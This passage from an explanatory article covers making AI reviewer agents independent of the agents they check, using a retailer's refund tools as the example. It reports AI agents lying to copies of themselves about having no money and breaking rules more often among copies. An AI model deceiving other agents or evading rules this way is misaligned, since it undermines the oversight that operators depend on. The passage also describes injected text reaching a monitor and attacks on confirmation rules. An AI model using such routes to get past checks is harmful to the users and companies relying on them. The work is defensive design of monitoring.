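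Copies of the same model did not always act as one party either. In the Claude town, where agents had different roles and separate balances, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent falsely claimed to have no money when asking other copies for some.

These results are mildly reassuring about deliberate collusion, but the models were small or mid-sized and chosen for their cost. The instructions also encouraged some agents to lobby before votes, so the number of offers is a poor guide to what ordinary business agents would do. Few trades were completed, but future agents may still be able to complete them.

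The surrounding agents also seemed to affect behaviour. Grok agents broke the town's rules in 4.6% of their actions when surrounded by copies of themselves, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. A reviewer tested alone may therefore behave differently once it exchanges messages with the agents whose tools it reviews.

### Making the reviewer more independent

Each of the four shared causes needs its own remedy. Using a model from another provider, as Zhou does, addresses the shared weights. This costs little and probably helps somewhat, but the measured correlations between model families are too high to treat the two models as independent. The retailer should test candidate reviewers on its own agents' past faults and choose the one that misses the fewest, giving less weight to which provider made it.

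Separate channels protect the reviewer from injected text, because it can work from the code and the company's refund policy without seeing customers' notes or the author's explanation. An attacker's sentence can still reach the reviewer through a comment or variable name in the code. The harness could remove comments and rename variables before the review, but the reviewer would then lose some information about what the program is supposed to do.

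If agent instances share memory, the reviewer should start each review without saved notes. If it needs stored facts, the harness should record where each one came from. Louck's system, TMA-NM, records the source when the agent saves an item. Both TMA-NM and Agent libOS keep the source label when the agent later rewrites the item.

TMA-NM also has a rule about who can vouch for untrusted information. If a value that matters to an action, such as the recipient of a payment, comes from an untrusted source, at least two independent trusted principals must confirm it. Otherwise the user has to authorise that exact action. Louck treats two principals as independent only if they meet three conditions:

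- They have different cryptographic identities.
- Different organisations or administrators control them.
- They do not take their data from the same source.

A company's customer register and a confirmation from the bank could qualify as independent, but two refund agents that read the same order database would not, however many credentials the operator gave them.

Louck tested attacks in which the attacker controls some of the trusted principals. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with three models, where k is the number of confirmations the rule requires.

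| Principals under the attacker's control | k | Counting identities only | Also checking who controls them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two with separate control | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two under the same control | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two with separate control | 3 | 0% | 0% |

When the two principals had the same controller, simply counting identities gave no protection, while the full rule treated them as one principal. The zeros follow almost directly from the design, which blocks any action without enough valid confirmations. They depend on the system correctly labelling each source and identifying which principals share a controller or data supplier.

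Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions and at least three for large payments or changes to permissions. If an action gets too few confirmations, the system asks the user. Raising k, the number of confirmations required, therefore gives people more requests to read.

The rule suits facts that someone else has on record, such as a bank account number or the time a parcel arrived. It is less useful for certifying a program, because no one can check a register to confirm that batch_refund never pays twice. Louck's three conditions also do not cover training, so two reviewing models from different companies could satisfy them all and still overlook the same fault. For certification, the retailer would need a further condition based on how often the two reviewers miss the same known faults.

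The most obvious way to avoid using the same model weights at every step is to have a person do one of the steps. But this helps little if the person rarely notices problems. In Anthropic's test, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If 2.6% of the tools that pass a model's review are harmful, an independent person who catches 13.6% of the harmful ones would reduce that share to about 2.3%. A person who catches 80% would reduce it to 0.5%.

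That person also needs information that did not come from the author. If batch_refund's author writes the summary for the manager, the summary may omit a risk that the program also fails to handle. The harness can instead run the tool against a simulated payment service and list every payment the tool would make. The manager can then compare the list with the courier's record of late parcels. The manager is often also the operator who set the agents to work, so the largest payments need approval from someone in another department, which the operator cannot give.
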